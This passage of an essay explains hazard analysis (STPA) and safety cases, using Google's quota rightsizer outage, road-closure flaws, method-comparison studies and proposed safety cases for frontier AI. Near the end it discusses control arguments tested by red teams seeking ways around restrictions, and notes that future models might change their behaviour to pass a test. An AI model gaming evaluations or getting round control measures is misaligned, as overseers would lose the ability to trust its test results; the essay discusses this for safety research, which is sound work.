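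Leveson and Thomas say that the four categories are provably complete. But the analyst still has to supply the contexts, and can fill in all four categories while missing the context that matters. Google's podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein* accordingly describes STPA as a human-driven process.

A workshop exercise by Thomas, Klein and Holthaus (2026), in *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*, shows why a hazard analysis may need people with different expertise. The control action is a rollback, in which an engineer returns a faulty service to its previous version. Rolling back is unsafe if the old version has a security problem or is incompatible with the database's current structure, and not rolling back is unsafe if the new version is corrupting data or does not comply with the law. A security specialist, a database engineer, an operator and a lawyer might each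 think of a different danger.

The team also has to keep an unsafe action on the list when a safeguard exists, because STPA is a worst-case analysis and the safeguard may not work. So a harmful quota cut stays on the list despite the delay before it, and the team still has to ask how the delay could fail to help.

### Loss scenarios

In the last step, the team explains how each unsafe action could come about and how a correct action could fail to have its intended effect. Falzone and Sloss sort the possibilities for the rightsizer into four groups:

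- **The rightsizer behaves incorrectly.** It has the right usage figure, for example, but calculates the wrong quota from it.
- **The rightsizer receives incorrect feedback, or none.** Its calculation is right, but the usage figure is too low.
- **The quota system never receives the rightsizer's instruction.** A message that corrects an earlier cut might get lost.
- **The quota system behaves incorrectly.** It might receive the right instruction and apply it to the wrong service.

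The 2018 handbook lists many possible causes for this step. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) presents a more formal approach, partly because beginners can get stuck and partly to help reviewers find gaps. A reviewer can at least check whether the team considered all four groups for each unsafe action.

A scenario needs more detail than a label such as "sensor failure". In an unfinished example from Leveson and Thomas, an aircraft lands and its automatic brakes do not engage because the brake computer has received no touchdown signal. They then ask why. The wheels might be sliding on a wet runway instead of turning, a crosswind landing might have produced conflicting signals, or the computer's filtering might have delayed the wheel-speed reading. A pilot could suggest some of these causes and a programmer others. If "wet runway" and "signal filtering" were only entries on two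 separate lists, their importance would be easy to miss.

Someone usually has to ask the experts for these explanations. *STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025) suggests asking why an engineer would see errors and still not roll back a service. One possible answer it gives is that developers and reliability engineers share on-call duty, and each group expects the other to respond. Either group could honestly tell a safety reviewer that someone was dealing with the alerts, even if no one was.

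In one industrial project that Leveson and Thomas describe, the team spent about a quarter of its time answering technical "what if" questions that had not come up before. Reading the code or calling a colleague can answer some of these questions, but no expert knows the answers to others. STPA cannot supply those answers, but it can turn a gap that nobody had noticed into a written question, provided someone thinks to ask it.

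### The cut that waited for weeks

Falzone and Sloss write that when Google's engineers worked through the four groups for the rightsizer, one scenario quickly stood out. The usage figure came from several data collectors and some complicated logic for combining their results. If that figure was too low, the rightsizer would shrink the quota to match, as designed.

In 2021 this happened to a critical service. The rightsizer received an incorrect usage figure and calculated a quota far below what the service was using. The safeguard delayed the cut for several weeks, but no one received notice that it was pending. Then the quota fell, and a significant outage followed.

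Before the analysis, engineers had paid close attention to the algorithm that adjusted quotas, but they knew less about the path that supplied its usage figures. The command and the feedback are both arrows in the control structure, and the analyst has to ask about both. The discussion therefore moved from the rightsizer's own code to data collectors that other people may well have maintained, and then to the engineers who were supposed to catch mistakes. Many of the improvements were in parts of the system that had seemed unrelated to the rightsizer.

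Falzone and Sloss say that Google often finds the feedback path less well understood than the control path. Holthaus has the same impression and adds that developers spend less time designing feedback, if they spend any. This is plausible, since developers usually see a program's commands, but not its inputs, as their own work.

Holthaus also describes what appears to be the same outage. Falzone and Sloss say that nobody received any feedback about the cut, whereas Holthaus says that it was due after 30 days and that there were indicators it was coming, but no engineer was monitoring them. If the system sent no notice, Google needed to create one, but if the indicators existed, it needed to make someone responsible for watching them.

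The date of Falzone and Sloss's example is also slightly puzzling. Bergen and Grant (2020) reported in *Google blames Gmail, YouTube outage on error in user ID system* that a Google outage disrupted Gmail and YouTube in December 2020. SecurityWeek quotes Google's explanation that leftover parts of an old quota system reported the user ID service's usage as zero, and that its quota was cut automatically after a grace period expired. Existing safety checks did not cover zero reported load for a single service, according to the company's report, which SiliconANGLE (2020) also quotes. Falzone and Sloss do not name the service in their example. They may have the year wrong, or Google may have had two outages with much the same cause. Two outages would be more troubling, because Google had already published an explanation of the first when the second happened.

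Falzone and Sloss published Google's own account of the rightsizer three years after the outage. They describe the analysis first and then the outage, but do not say which happened first. Anyone who already knows the outcome will look closely at the usage figures. The example therefore shows how STPA can lead to the fault, but not whether analysts would have picked it out beforehand from all the other scenarios. Only a test on people who do not know the outcome could show that.

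Klein and colleagues describe a flaw that Google says it found before it caused an incident. A system receives lists of closed roads from another organisation and passes the closures to Google Maps. One component compares each new list with the previous one and sends on the differences, and another updates the map. Suppose 25th Street first appears on the second list, but the instruction to close it never takes effect. The third list also includes 25th Street, so the first component finds no difference to send. The system therefore never retries the closure, and drivers continue to see an open road.

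Every component worked as designed. The comparison component treated the last list as though it matched the map, and received no feedback from the map to correct that error. The slides show that the system's design was split across two documents, so a careful reviewer could have approved each one and still missed the flaw. Google is again the only source for what happened, but the engineers did not have an outage to guide them.

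### What the analyst leaves out

Each of these analyses depends on where someone drew the system boundary. Leveson and Thomas recommend including whatever the designers have some control over. For a nuclear plant, that includes the release of radioactive material but not the direction of the wind. The boundary can be hard to choose. In Washington State, a rental company fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. Parked cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the device disabled them, and the ferry system came to a standstill until there were enough tow trucks to remove them. An analysis of the car alone would have found that the device worked as intended, and nobody would have thought to invite the ferry operator. Similarly, if the boundary encloses only the rightsizer, its usage figures are an outside input, and the people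 who produce them have no reason to attend.

The analyst also chooses how much detail to show, since too much makes the diagram unreadable and too little can hide the problem. A single arrow labeled "current usage" looks harmless, but it doesn't show how many collectors contribute to it. Holthaus found that choosing the right level of detail was one of the hardest things to teach in a two-day workshop.

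Leveson and Thomas give an example from aircraft electronics, taken from Gregg Bartley and Barbara Lingberg of the US Federal Aviation Administration. Several systems on an aircraft may share a signal called "flaps extended". It could mean that the pilot has moved the lever, that the flaps have left the "up" position, or that they have reached the first extended position, which can take another 5 to 10 seconds. After a hydraulic failure, the lever may have moved while the flaps have not. If the flap team changes how it computes the signal, the document that defines the interface can stay the same. Bartley and Lingberg argue that only the designers of the systems that use the signal can judge whether the change is dangerous. An arrow labeled "flaps extended" in a control structure helps only if someone asks what the signal means and those designers are there to object.

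Some dangers are difficult to show in a control structure, however detailed it is. Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that a control structure does not usually represent physical proximity or the spread of fire, so the cable that a fire on the platform could burn through might not appear on it. Someone may still mention the cable when the team discusses loss of power, but a drawing of the building would be more useful for identifying that danger.

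A hazard analysis also depends on who takes part. Leveson and Thomas recommend a small team of different specialists, with a facilitator who knows the method, but they admit that personalities matter. Designers know the most about a system but may take the analysis as a criticism of their work, and some argue that an unsafe action is impossible and should come off the list. Outsiders know less but are often more willing to suggest flaws, and testers are usually eager to. If the designer is also the most senior person present, the team may drop a hazard without recording it.

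In one large organisation, a team of eight used STPA on a new automated manufacturing process. They came from integration, engineering, operations and maintenance, and finished in three weeks with about 300 hours of work in total. The whole group met only twice, for less than three hours each time. Most of the work took place in conversations between the facilitator and the expert on each part of the process. The facilitator was a master's student who had trained in STPA but knew little about the process at the start.

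By the end, the student had probably heard more about how the parts worked together than any of the specialists had. The analysis may therefore have brought the student close to an integrated understanding, but the student was not the person who had to approve the process. A signatory who wants the same understanding should attend the group meetings, or at least talk to the facilitator at length before signing.

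## How much hazard analyses find, and what they miss

The quota cut and the missing road closure show that STPA can find dangerous combinations, but engineers tend to publish the analyses that worked. Learning whether STPA finds more than older methods requires applying several methods to the same system and comparing the results. Early comparisons favoured STPA. In one, analysts working on NextGen, the programme to modernise American air traffic control, found 19 safety requirements that were missing from two official documents. However, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) point out in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* that the people making such comparisons had usually been involved in developing STPA.

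### Nine lists from 21 students

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared STPA with fault trees and failure modes analysis. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner knew of no earlier controlled experiment that had done so. They randomly split 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. Most of the students knew something about software in machines but little about safety analysis. Each group analysed a train door controller, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system, using a different method for each. The groups used the methods in different orders, so each system was analysed once with each method.

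The students had two hours of training in each method and two hours to apply it. They then merged their individual lists of software safety requirements into one list per group. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner counted the entries and sorted them into types, such as requirements about missing inputs or wrong outputs.

| Method | Average share of all requirements reported | Average share of requirement types covered | Average time |
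|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| Failure modes analysis | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |

STPA's lead over both other methods in the first column is statistically significant. STPA also took longer, but compared with failure modes analysis, the students got a share about a third larger in about a quarter more time.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first column "recall", which normally means the proportion of what was there that a search found. Nobody knew how many requirements there were to find, so they divided each group's total by the total for all three methods. The three shares add up to 100 per cent, so either no two groups wrote down the same requirement, which is hard to believe for a train door, or the count included duplicates. The column therefore shows which method produced the longest lists, but not how much the lists overlapped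 or what each method missed. A group that split one requirement into three would have scored better. The comparison also rests on nine lists, three for each method, which is a much smaller sample than 21 students suggests.

The experiment also did not test whether a method can gather scattered knowledge. Everyone in a group read the same description of the brakes, so nobody had a fact that the others lacked, unlike the night operator at the petrol depot. Comparing the students' individual lists with the merged ones might have shown what the discussion added, but Abdulkhaleq and Wagner give results only for the merged lists.

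### The same car, analysed twice

Sulaman and colleagues compared two analyses of a system that warns a driver about an obstacle ahead and brakes if the driver does not react. One analyst had used STPA in an earlier study. A second analyst then applied failure modes analysis, working from the same documents without looking at the first results. They roughly estimated that the two analyses took about the same time.

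Both analysts found 13 of the 30 hazards. Nine appeared only in the STPA results and eight only in the failure modes analysis. A signatory who had commissioned only one analysis would have missed eight or nine hazards.

The two methods also found similar kinds of hazard. The failure modes analysis identified several software errors, although advocates of STPA had claimed that older methods could not. STPA gave more detailed causes, especially for communication errors between components, which Sulaman and colleagues attribute to its standard questions about whether an action is missing, wrong or mistimed. Those details matter if the aim is to combine what different people know, because a programmer learns much less from "the brakes fail to engage" than from an account of which message arrived late. Failure modes analysis has the practical advantage of scoring each failure for severity, likelihood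 and difficulty of detection, so a busy team knows where to start.

A different analyst used each method, so either the analyst or the method could explain the differences. Sulaman and colleagues say that two analysts who start with the same information are highly likely to reach different results, but they think their analysts had enough experience to make this a minor problem. That is hard to accept, because one had spent five years in safety research and the other 20 years in industry, and people with such different careers probably worry about different things.

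### Google's own figures

In an article for USENIX, a computing association, Falzone and Sloss say that Google has used STPA to find hundreds of scenarios and deal with them before they caused an outage, and that each analysis took "engineer-weeks". This is Google's account of its own work. They do not report how many analyses the company carried out, how many of the scenarios were serious, or how many an ordinary design review would have caught.

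Google's podcast gives more detail about the system that passes road closures to Google Maps. Its developers were ready to launch when Klein asked them for an hour and a half, and in that time they found about three flaws. They asked for another session. Five engineers eventually spent about 27 hours between them and found seven design flaws after examining only about a fifth of the control structure. That total, less than four hours per flaw, included the repairs, which took little work because nobody had built the system yet and the engineers only had to rewrite the design document.

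This is fairly good evidence that an analysis can reveal what its contributors had not seen separately. The developers knew the design and had approved it, but still found seven flaws in it once someone questioned them together. Jeffrey Snover, a senior Google engineer, says that facilitators often meet silence when they ask a team what its system is meant to achieve. Each developer presumably had some idea, but they may never have compared their answers. The story doesn't include a comparison group of engineers who spent 27 hours arguing about the design without STPA, and such a group might have found some of the seven flaws too.

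An earlier pilot at Google took two engineers five months of part-time work. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) cites Google's conclusion that the same analysis, done at the start, would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Google reached this conclusion already knowing which incidents had happened.

### AI developers, seen from outside

Mylius found that AI developers' published safety frameworks mentioned workshops and discussions with experts but no systematic way of finding hazards. Rismani and colleagues had applied STPA to case studies of narrower AI systems in 2024. Mylius tried it on a frontier AI model, starting from a published sketch of a safety case about an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might leak the company's secrets.

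Mylius listed 18 hazards and followed up one. The analysis spelled out several technical, human and organisational causes that the sketch had not. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the sketch's writers had not meant it to be exhaustive, and Mylius accepts that another systematic method might have found the same causes. Mylius also had no real company's system to examine, so could not check whether developers had already dealt with these causes.

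Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, tried to help with the part of STPA that depends on the analyst's imagination. For each part of a control loop, including the controller and the sensors, they wrote prompts about the characteristics of AI that could make that part inadequate. An analyst who understands control but not machine learning could use the prompts to think of contexts they would otherwise miss. The prompts cover only a simple control loop in its operating phase, and leave out groups of AI agents, systems that modify their own training, and controllers made up of both people and AI. Barrett and colleagues call it an open question whether the framework would apply to AI far more capable than today's.

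*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest of these analyses. It examines a generic AI company, modeled from public documents, that uses a coding agent on its own software. It combines STPA with two related methods. One checks whether a written plan assigns every responsibility and provides the necessary feedback. The other, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, examines how ordinary variations in people's work can combine dangerously.

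The check of the written plans found that developers describe their monitoring and access controls in some detail but often do not say who keeps the underlying policies up to date. The plans name someone authorized to expand a model's use but no one authorized to restrict it. STPA showed that a correct decision to intervene can come too late, and the third method showed that safeguards can weaken through everyday use without anyone making an obvious mistake. Carlucci and colleagues argue that testing the model alone would reveal none of these problems, which seems right, since they concern the company around the model.

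Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that a gap in the public documents may not exist inside a company. They had no operational data to show whether safeguards weaken in this way, so they did not rank their findings by severity. They also discarded two of their own patterns, one because it was unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed, and the other because it turned out to be ordinary software quality management. An analyst who doesn't know the actual company may have trouble telling which of the remaining findings should also be discarded.

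All three teams worked from outside, so they could combine only what others had already published. Their results give a developer some good questions to answer, but they do not show how much its own engineers, security staff and managers would discover by doing the analysis together.

### Knowing when to stop

Mylius argues that without a systematic method, nobody can be highly certain that an analysis has missed no significant risk. Even a systematic method cannot provide that certainty, because analysts who use one can still forget to include someone, such as a ferry operator, in their diagram of the system.

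Google's engineers rarely finish an analysis. Klein says they find so much in the first fifth that they run out of time for the rest, and they choose what to fix partly by what the fix would cost. Snover contrasts this with the stricter approach taught at MIT, where STPA originated, which requires engineers to deal with every scenario. He associates that approach with nuclear plants and aircraft carriers. Stopping early is sensible for many commercial services, but the person who signs off on a petrol depot should at least know which parts of the analysis the engineers left undone.

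Mylius suggests concentrating on the hazards that worry people most. This makes good use of limited time, but it helps only with hazards someone has already thought of.

When two analyses are done separately, a method biologists use to count fish can give a rough estimate of how many hazards both missed. The failure modes analyst found 21 hazards in the car, and the STPA analyst found 13 of those, or 62 per cent. If the STPA analyst found the same proportion of all the hazards, the 22 found with STPA were 62 per cent of about 36. The analysts found 30 between them, so five or six would remain. Sulaman and colleagues do not make this estimate, and it is probably too low. It assumes that the two searches were independent and that every hazard was equally easy to find, but both analysts read the same documents, and either would have found it hard to spot a danger that the documents gave no sign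 of.

### A different team, a different list

Carlucci and colleagues say that other analysts working from the same sources would plausibly draw a different control structure and find different hazards. They consider this normal for such methods, which are meant to expose the analysts' judgements so that others can check them. This is a fair but incomplete answer. A reviewer can see that the team drew the system boundary around the company and object to that, but would find it much harder to object to the absence of a hazard that only another team would have raised.

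Neither experiment shows how large this effect is. At Stuttgart, only one group used each method on each system, and in the car study the two analysts used different methods. To measure agreement, several teams would have to apply the same method to the same system. Someone would then have to judge whether differently worded entries describe the same hazard. In the car study, the second analyst spotted a match that the first had overlooked.

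An organisation can address the problem by having a second small team analyse the system separately, then comparing the two teams' results. If 27 hours of work can find seven flaws, a second team is affordable for most systems that could kill someone. A hazard may appear on only one list because only one team included an operator.

Generating scenarios with a language model takes even less work. Carlucci and colleagues did this and reviewed the output themselves, but they warn that the model's suggestions can skew which scenarios people consider. Mylius hopes that such models will reduce the burden on human experts. Using them might produce longer lists of scenarios, but if a company also has a language model question its experts, it may end up with nobody who has discussed the scenarios with them.

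### Finding a hazard and understanding it

Suppose one team at the depot writes "gauge fails", "switch fails" and "valve jams", while another writes only "gauge and switch lose power together". The first team has found more hazards, but a signatory would learn more about how the depot could overflow from the second team's entry.

None of these experiments, company reports and AI analyses measured whether people who read a finished hazard analysis understand the system better. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner asked students whether each method's procedure and notation were clear, which they call understandability, and the three methods scored about the same. But a student can find a table clear without being able to predict what the brakes will do. Mylius suggests that control structure diagrams can quickly give decision-makers a mental model of an unfamiliar system, which is plausible but which Mylius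 did not test. A simple test would be to give some managers the hazard analysis and others the ordinary design documents, then ask both groups what would happen if a contractor ran the gauge and the switch from one power supply.

Some benefits of a hazard analysis don't depend on the reader's understanding. Google's engineers removed seven flaws by rewriting a design document, and drivers benefit from that even if no manager reads the analysis. The person signing off mainly needs to understand the hazards that the engineers could not remove, because signing means accepting them.

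## Joining the findings into a safety argument

Once a hazard analysis is finished, engineers must argue in the safety case that the measures against the hazards are enough. They start from one claim about the whole system and keep splitting it into smaller claims until each is small enough for a test report or a calculation to support.

Reviewers naturally look hard at the evidence, but an argument can also go wrong where it divides a claim into smaller ones. Suppose the petrol depot's engineers argue that the tank will not overflow because the gauge and the switch both work. Even if excellent test results supported both claims, the tank could still overflow if the two devices lost power together.

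The philosopher Stephen Toulmin separated the parts of such a step in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). The *claim* is what someone wants others to accept, and the *grounds* are the facts they offer for it. The *warrant* is the general rule that leads from the grounds to the claim, and it may need *backing*, which is support for the rule itself. A *qualifier* shows how strong the claim is, and a *rebuttal* names the exceptions. An engineer at the depot might say that the switch will almost certainly work tonight because it passed its monthly test last week. The unspoken warrant is that a switch that passes its test nearly always works until the next test. Ten years of depot records might serve as backing, and a loss of power would be an exception.

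People leave warrants unstated because they find them obvious. An electrician who has seen such switches corrode within two weeks would dispute this warrant, but only if someone had written it down.

Toulmin also thought that some features of a good argument are the same in every field while others are specific to one field. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (McGeorge and Glomsrud, 2024) uses this distinction to explain how specialists from very different fields can contribute to one safety case. An argument about a steel plate can have the same structure as an argument about a chatbot, but it takes a metallurgist to judge the warrant about steel.

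### Drawing the argument

Engineers once wrote safety arguments almost entirely in prose. REF's *The Goal Structuring Notation*, a case study of research at the University of York, describes the results as unclear, badly structured and hard to follow. In the early 1990s, researchers at York responded with Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a way of drawing the argument as a diagram that draws heavily on Toulmin's model of argument. The current definition, in the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) from Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), gives the notation six main elements.

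| Element | What it holds | Example from the depot |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim | The tank will not overflow |
| Strategy | How the smaller claims support the larger one | Argue over each way the inlet valve could stay open |
| Solution | A reference to evidence | Last month's switch test |
| Context | The conditions in which the claim applies | Deliveries by road tanker only |
| Assumption | A statement the author deliberately leaves unsupported | Drivers never bypass the valve |
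| Justification | A reason for a claim or strategy | An industry standard recommends this approach |

A hollow diamond marks a claim that the author has not developed yet, so a signatory can see unfinished work that might go unnoticed in eight hundred pages of prose.

The assumptions are probably the most useful part of the diagram. In one of SCSC's examples, the strategy is to show that engineers have eliminated every hazard, and an oval beside it contains the assumption "All credible hazards have been identified." In the study of the car's automatic brakes, the analyst who used failure modes analysis missed nine hazards. A safety case built on that analysis could have had a diagram that looked flawless, even though this assumption was false.

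The Safety-Critical Systems Club expects Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) to help people understand an argument and agree on it sooner, but says that drawing an argument does not make it true. A diagram can also become too big to be useful. Haddon-Cave, who led the Nimrod inquiry, complained that consultants' charts were yards long and had become an end in themselves. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* describes a simpler version of GSN, the claim tree.

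Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) is the main alternative. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular thing, and evidence as something that establishes facts people can trust. The argument is the rule that connects them, much like Toulmin's warrant. Buhl and colleagues point out that GSN users instead use "argument" to mean the whole hierarchy of claims. A reviewer who asks "where is the argument?" may therefore be asking for one missing rule or for the entire case.

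GSN gives assumptions and context their own symbols, while CAE draws attention to the rule behind each step. A GSN strategy can easily be just a label, such as "argue over each hazard", with no reason to think that arguing this way is sufficient. McGeorge and Glomsrud want authors to justify every strategy. A signatory should ask for these justifications too, because a bad way of dividing the argument is hard to spot when nobody has explained it.

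### An illustrative case for quota cuts

The following illustrative safety case concerns a program like Google's quota rightsizer. It does not come from Google, and its teams, figures and evidence are invented.

The top claim is that no quota cut leaves a service with less capacity than it needs. The rightsizer sets each new quota at 1.2 times the usage reported to it. The strategy is to split the claim by the four kinds of scenario that Falzone and Sloss used in their analysis.

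| What could go wrong | Claim | Team | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rightsizer behaves incorrectly | Each new quota is at least 1.2 times the reported usage | Rightsizer developers | Inspection of the formula and the code |
| The rightsizer receives incorrect feedback | Reported usage is never more than 5% too low | Monitoring team | Comparison with separate measurements |
| An instruction does not arrive | A lost instruction never leaves a service short | Network team | Tests that deliberately drop messages |
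| The quota system behaves incorrectly | Each service receives exactly the quota the rightsizer set for it | Quota system team | Audit of instructions against actual quotas |

A good way to test a split is to imagine that every smaller claim is true and the top claim is still false. Suppose a service processes orders for gifts and uses little capacity in August. The rightsizer correctly measures its usage, calculates a smaller quota and sends it to the quota system, which applies it. In December the service runs out of capacity, even though all four teams' claims were true.

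The case needs another claim, that no service will outgrow its new quota before someone can restore it. The people who run the gift service know about December, but none of them is on the four teams. Here the safety case helps gather scattered knowledge, because testing the split shows whose knowledge is missing. But someone using the diagram still has to think of December, or of services whose demand changes, and then find the people who know.

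The case also does not use the delay before each cut. The delay could support the top claim only if an engineer received notice and had time to act, and nobody received notice before the 2021 outage. An argument based on the delay would need its own branches, with the engineers as the controllers.

### Promises between teams

However carefully the developers inspect the rightsizer's formula, it protects a service only if the reported usage is roughly right. Suppose a service needs 100 units of capacity. If the reported usage is 95, the rightsizer sets a quota of 114, which is ample. Even a report of 84 would give a quota of just over 100. The developers therefore assume that reports will be at least 84 per cent of the true usage, and the monitoring team promises at least 95 per cent.

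In a *modular* safety case, each team argues for its own part in a separate module. McGeorge and Glomsrud, of the Norwegian assurance company DNV, describe what each team owes the others as a contract, under which a component must deliver its guarantee only when its surroundings satisfy a set of assumptions. One module contains the argument that a component keeps its contract. Each join between components has a separate module, which contains the argument that one team's guarantees satisfy another team's assumptions. *ACCESS* (2024), a paper on building safety-critical systems around such cases, describes a similar arrangement in GSN, with a third module that binds the safety cases of two components.

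For the rightsizer, joining the findings takes more than checking that 95 is more than 84. Suppose the monitoring team made its promise only for normal operation, when all four data collectors are running, and each collector reports a quarter of the service's usage. If one collector stops, the rightsizer receives a figure of 75 and sets a quota of 90. The service is then 10 units short, even though the monitoring team has kept its promise and the formula is correct.

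Under SCSC's rules, an author who supports a claim with a claim from another module also asserts that the contexts of the two claims are consistent. Whoever connected these two modules therefore asserted something false, very likely without noticing. One fix, which would need both teams, is for the monitoring team to promise to flag a silent collector and for the rightsizer to make no cuts until the flag clears.

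Modules can also support each other in a circle, which SCSC forbids. The rightsizer developers might rely on the monitoring team never to report zero usage by mistake, while the monitoring team relies on the rightsizer to reject a zero as absurd. Each module would look reasonable on its own, but neither team would be checking for false zeros.

McGeorge and Glomsrud see modules as a way for specialists to build and check their parts without having to know about the others. If a team replaces one component, the modules for the other components can often stay the same, and reviewers can concentrate on the argument that connects the modules. This is valuable in a large project, but it also lets most specialists finish their work without learning how the whole system behaves. The people who write the connecting arguments have the best chance of learning that, and a signatory should probably spend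 more time with them than with anyone else.

A contract also covers only dependencies that somebody has recognised. On the oil platform, neither the metallurgist nor the programmer had a reason to mention the power cable in a promise. McGeorge and Glomsrud point to a companion method for making the contracts complete, so that they also cover unexpected interactions. But any such method, like a hazard analysis, can cover only what someone has thought of.

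### Replacing the formula with a learned model

Suppose the developers replace the formula with a model trained on past usage to predict what each service will need. The model may well handle December better. The branches for lost instructions and the quota system stay the same, but the branch for the rightsizer's own behaviour needs a different kind of evidence.

With the formula, anyone could see that the quota would never fall below 1.2 times the reported usage. Nobody can read such a guarantee from the millions of numbers inside a trained model, so the developers have to rely on tests. They might replay 3,000 past cuts and find that the model would not have starved any service. By the usual statistical rule of thumb, the true failure rate could still be as high as about one in a thousand. If the program makes 10,000 cuts a month, about ten of them could starve a service. Even this estimate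 holds only if future cuts resemble the 3,000 in the test.

The agreement with the monitoring team changes too. A promise of 95 per cent was good enough because the developers could calculate what a low figure would do to the quota. A learned model might react to the same error by halving the quota, so the developers would no longer know whether 95 per cent was good enough, even though the monitoring team's work was as good as before.

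Lee and colleagues give several reasons why traditional safety cases are hard to apply to learned systems. Developers discover much of what a model can do only after training it. They often have no correct answer to test against, so they argue that the system is no worse than what came before. The rightsizer's usage records, for example, show what a service used, which may be less than it needed if it was already short of capacity. Its developers might show only that the model does no worse than the old formula, which could have had flaws that nobody found. An outside supplier may also update the model without the owner having any control over the change, and the 3,000 replays would then apply to a model that is no longer running.

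*A modular risk concept for complex systems* (2025) says that engineers can mostly draw on established theories and standards to justify confidence in a system, and need first-principles science where these are lacking. The rightsizer's developers have an easier option, which is to keep the old formula as a lower limit. The model would propose a quota, and a few lines of ordinary code would reject anything below 1.2 times the reported usage. Anyone could then inspect the part that matters for safety again. However, the model could never set a quota lower than the old formula's, so the company would save less capacity.

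### Arguments for frontier AI

That lower limit is a small example of a *control* argument, one of four kinds that Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, proposed for advanced AI. Each gives a different reason to believe that AI systems will not cause a catastrophe:

- **Inability:** they could not do it in any realistic setting, even without restrictions.
- **Control:** they might be able to do it without restrictions, but the measures around them prevent it.
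- **Trustworthiness:** they could do it, but they reliably behave as intended.
- **Deference:** AI advisers at least as credible as human decision-makers judge them to be safe.

An inability argument starts with a red team, a group of people who look for ways that users or AI systems could cause the catastrophe. They design simpler tasks that an AI system would have to manage before it could cause the catastrophe in any of those ways. The developers then train the system specifically for those tasks and show that it still fails. The argument also depends on the red team being nearly as inventive as the people who will later misuse the system. Clymer and colleagues admit that this is hard to justify, because a red team is unlikely to think of everything, including the extra software that users may connect to the model.

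The red team must be just as inventive when testing a control argument, because it looks for ways around the restrictions. The main difficulties for a trustworthiness argument are rare inputs that testing missed and differences between the tests and real use. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely on the four kinds of argument in roughly the order above as AI becomes more powerful. They rated 16 example arguments on practicality, how strong they could be and whether they would work for very powerful systems, and none got full marks on all three.

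Their framework also covers interactions between subsystems. Developers define the whole system, including its people and ordinary software, and state the outcomes they must prevent. They justify their assumptions about where the system will operate, then divide it into subsystems. They assess what each subsystem could do alone and then what several could do together. A developer who skipped the last step could have no argument about what the AI agents might do as a group, even with a good argument about each one.

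Buhl and colleagues organise a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence, and start by presuming that a system is unsafe. In their sketch of an inability argument, the objective is to keep the yearly chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below one in ten million. The developers argue that the model does not cross certain "red lines", or levels of dangerous capability. They allow for a year of improvements from better prompts and supporting software, and for some further training. Once that allowance is used up, they must write a new case.

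Buhl and colleagues mean the sketch only to show the form, and do not claim that such a case would be sound. But its evidence falls far short of its objective. Expert opinion, capability tests and red-team reports may show that a model is weak at making weapons, but it is hard to see how they could show that a disaster is less likely than one in ten million. There is also no agreement on the right number. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1 per cent as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe during a deployment, which is ten thousand times higher if the deployment lasts one year.

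Inability arguments will also stop working for models that are dangerous. Buhl and colleagues say that the methods for supporting the other kinds of argument are not well established, and that future models might change their behaviour to pass a test. Developers may then need evidence about how a model works internally, which they mostly lack.

Lee and colleagues published templates in January 2026 to make safety cases easier to write and compare. They sort claims into three types, arguments into five and evidence into seven, and combine these into patterns for common problems. One pattern covers systems that have no correct answer to test against, and another models that keep changing. They illustrate the approach with an AI system that helps a government evaluate tenders.

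Common labels would help reviewers, since companies may mean quite different things by "robustness claim". With a template, a team is also less likely to forget to say what happens after a model update. But a team that fills in every part may think it has finished, even though the rightsizer's developers could not have learned about December from any template.

### Arguing after the fact

Feakins and colleagues come from the older tradition of safety engineering, and their main objection is that under the AI proposals, developers justify deployment only after development is over. The developer tests a finished model, finds no serious problem and concludes that it is safe to release. In aerospace, they argue, an engine is safe because of the decisions engineers made throughout its design, and the tests before release are only one part of the case. An AI safety case should likewise cover what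 data the developers removed before training, why they chose a design whose reasoning is harder to read, and what they will do until they retire the model.

Clymer and colleagues did choose to focus on deployment, but said that developers could adapt the framework to decisions about further training. They also recommended that auditors keep checking a safety case after release and revoke the certification if new evidence undermines it. Buhl and colleagues have a better defence, because they advise developers to sketch the argument while still designing the model, use it to choose safeguards such as filtering the training data, and keep updating it after release. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this advice but find it too brief. Their criticism of the sketch is fair, because it includes details of the training in its description of the system but bases its argument on capability tests.

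Defenders of the AI proposals could also say that the comparison with engines is misleading. An engineer can calculate what a stronger bolt will do, but a developer who removes dangerous material from the training data still has to test the model to learn what difference it made. On this view, it is reasonable for safety arguments about AI to rely more on tests.

But tests can also miss problems that a record of development can reveal. Suppose the rightsizer's developers both trained and tested their model on data from January to October. The test results could be excellent and still not show that December was missing. A reviewer who asked how the developers had chosen the data would quickly find out.

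The other objections vary in strength. Feakins and colleagues criticise an AI safety case that supports a claim with evidence but no argument. That is a fair criticism of a case written in CAE, where the rule connecting evidence to claim matters most, but GSN allows evidence to support a claim directly, as it does for the goals in their own GSN example. They also object to a proposal by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute for a separate "pretraining safety case", because it would split up decisions that affect one another. Yet engineers have long split large safety cases into modules. The danger is in omitting the argument that connects the modules, for example an argument that the safeguards added later are adequate for whatever the model learned earlier.

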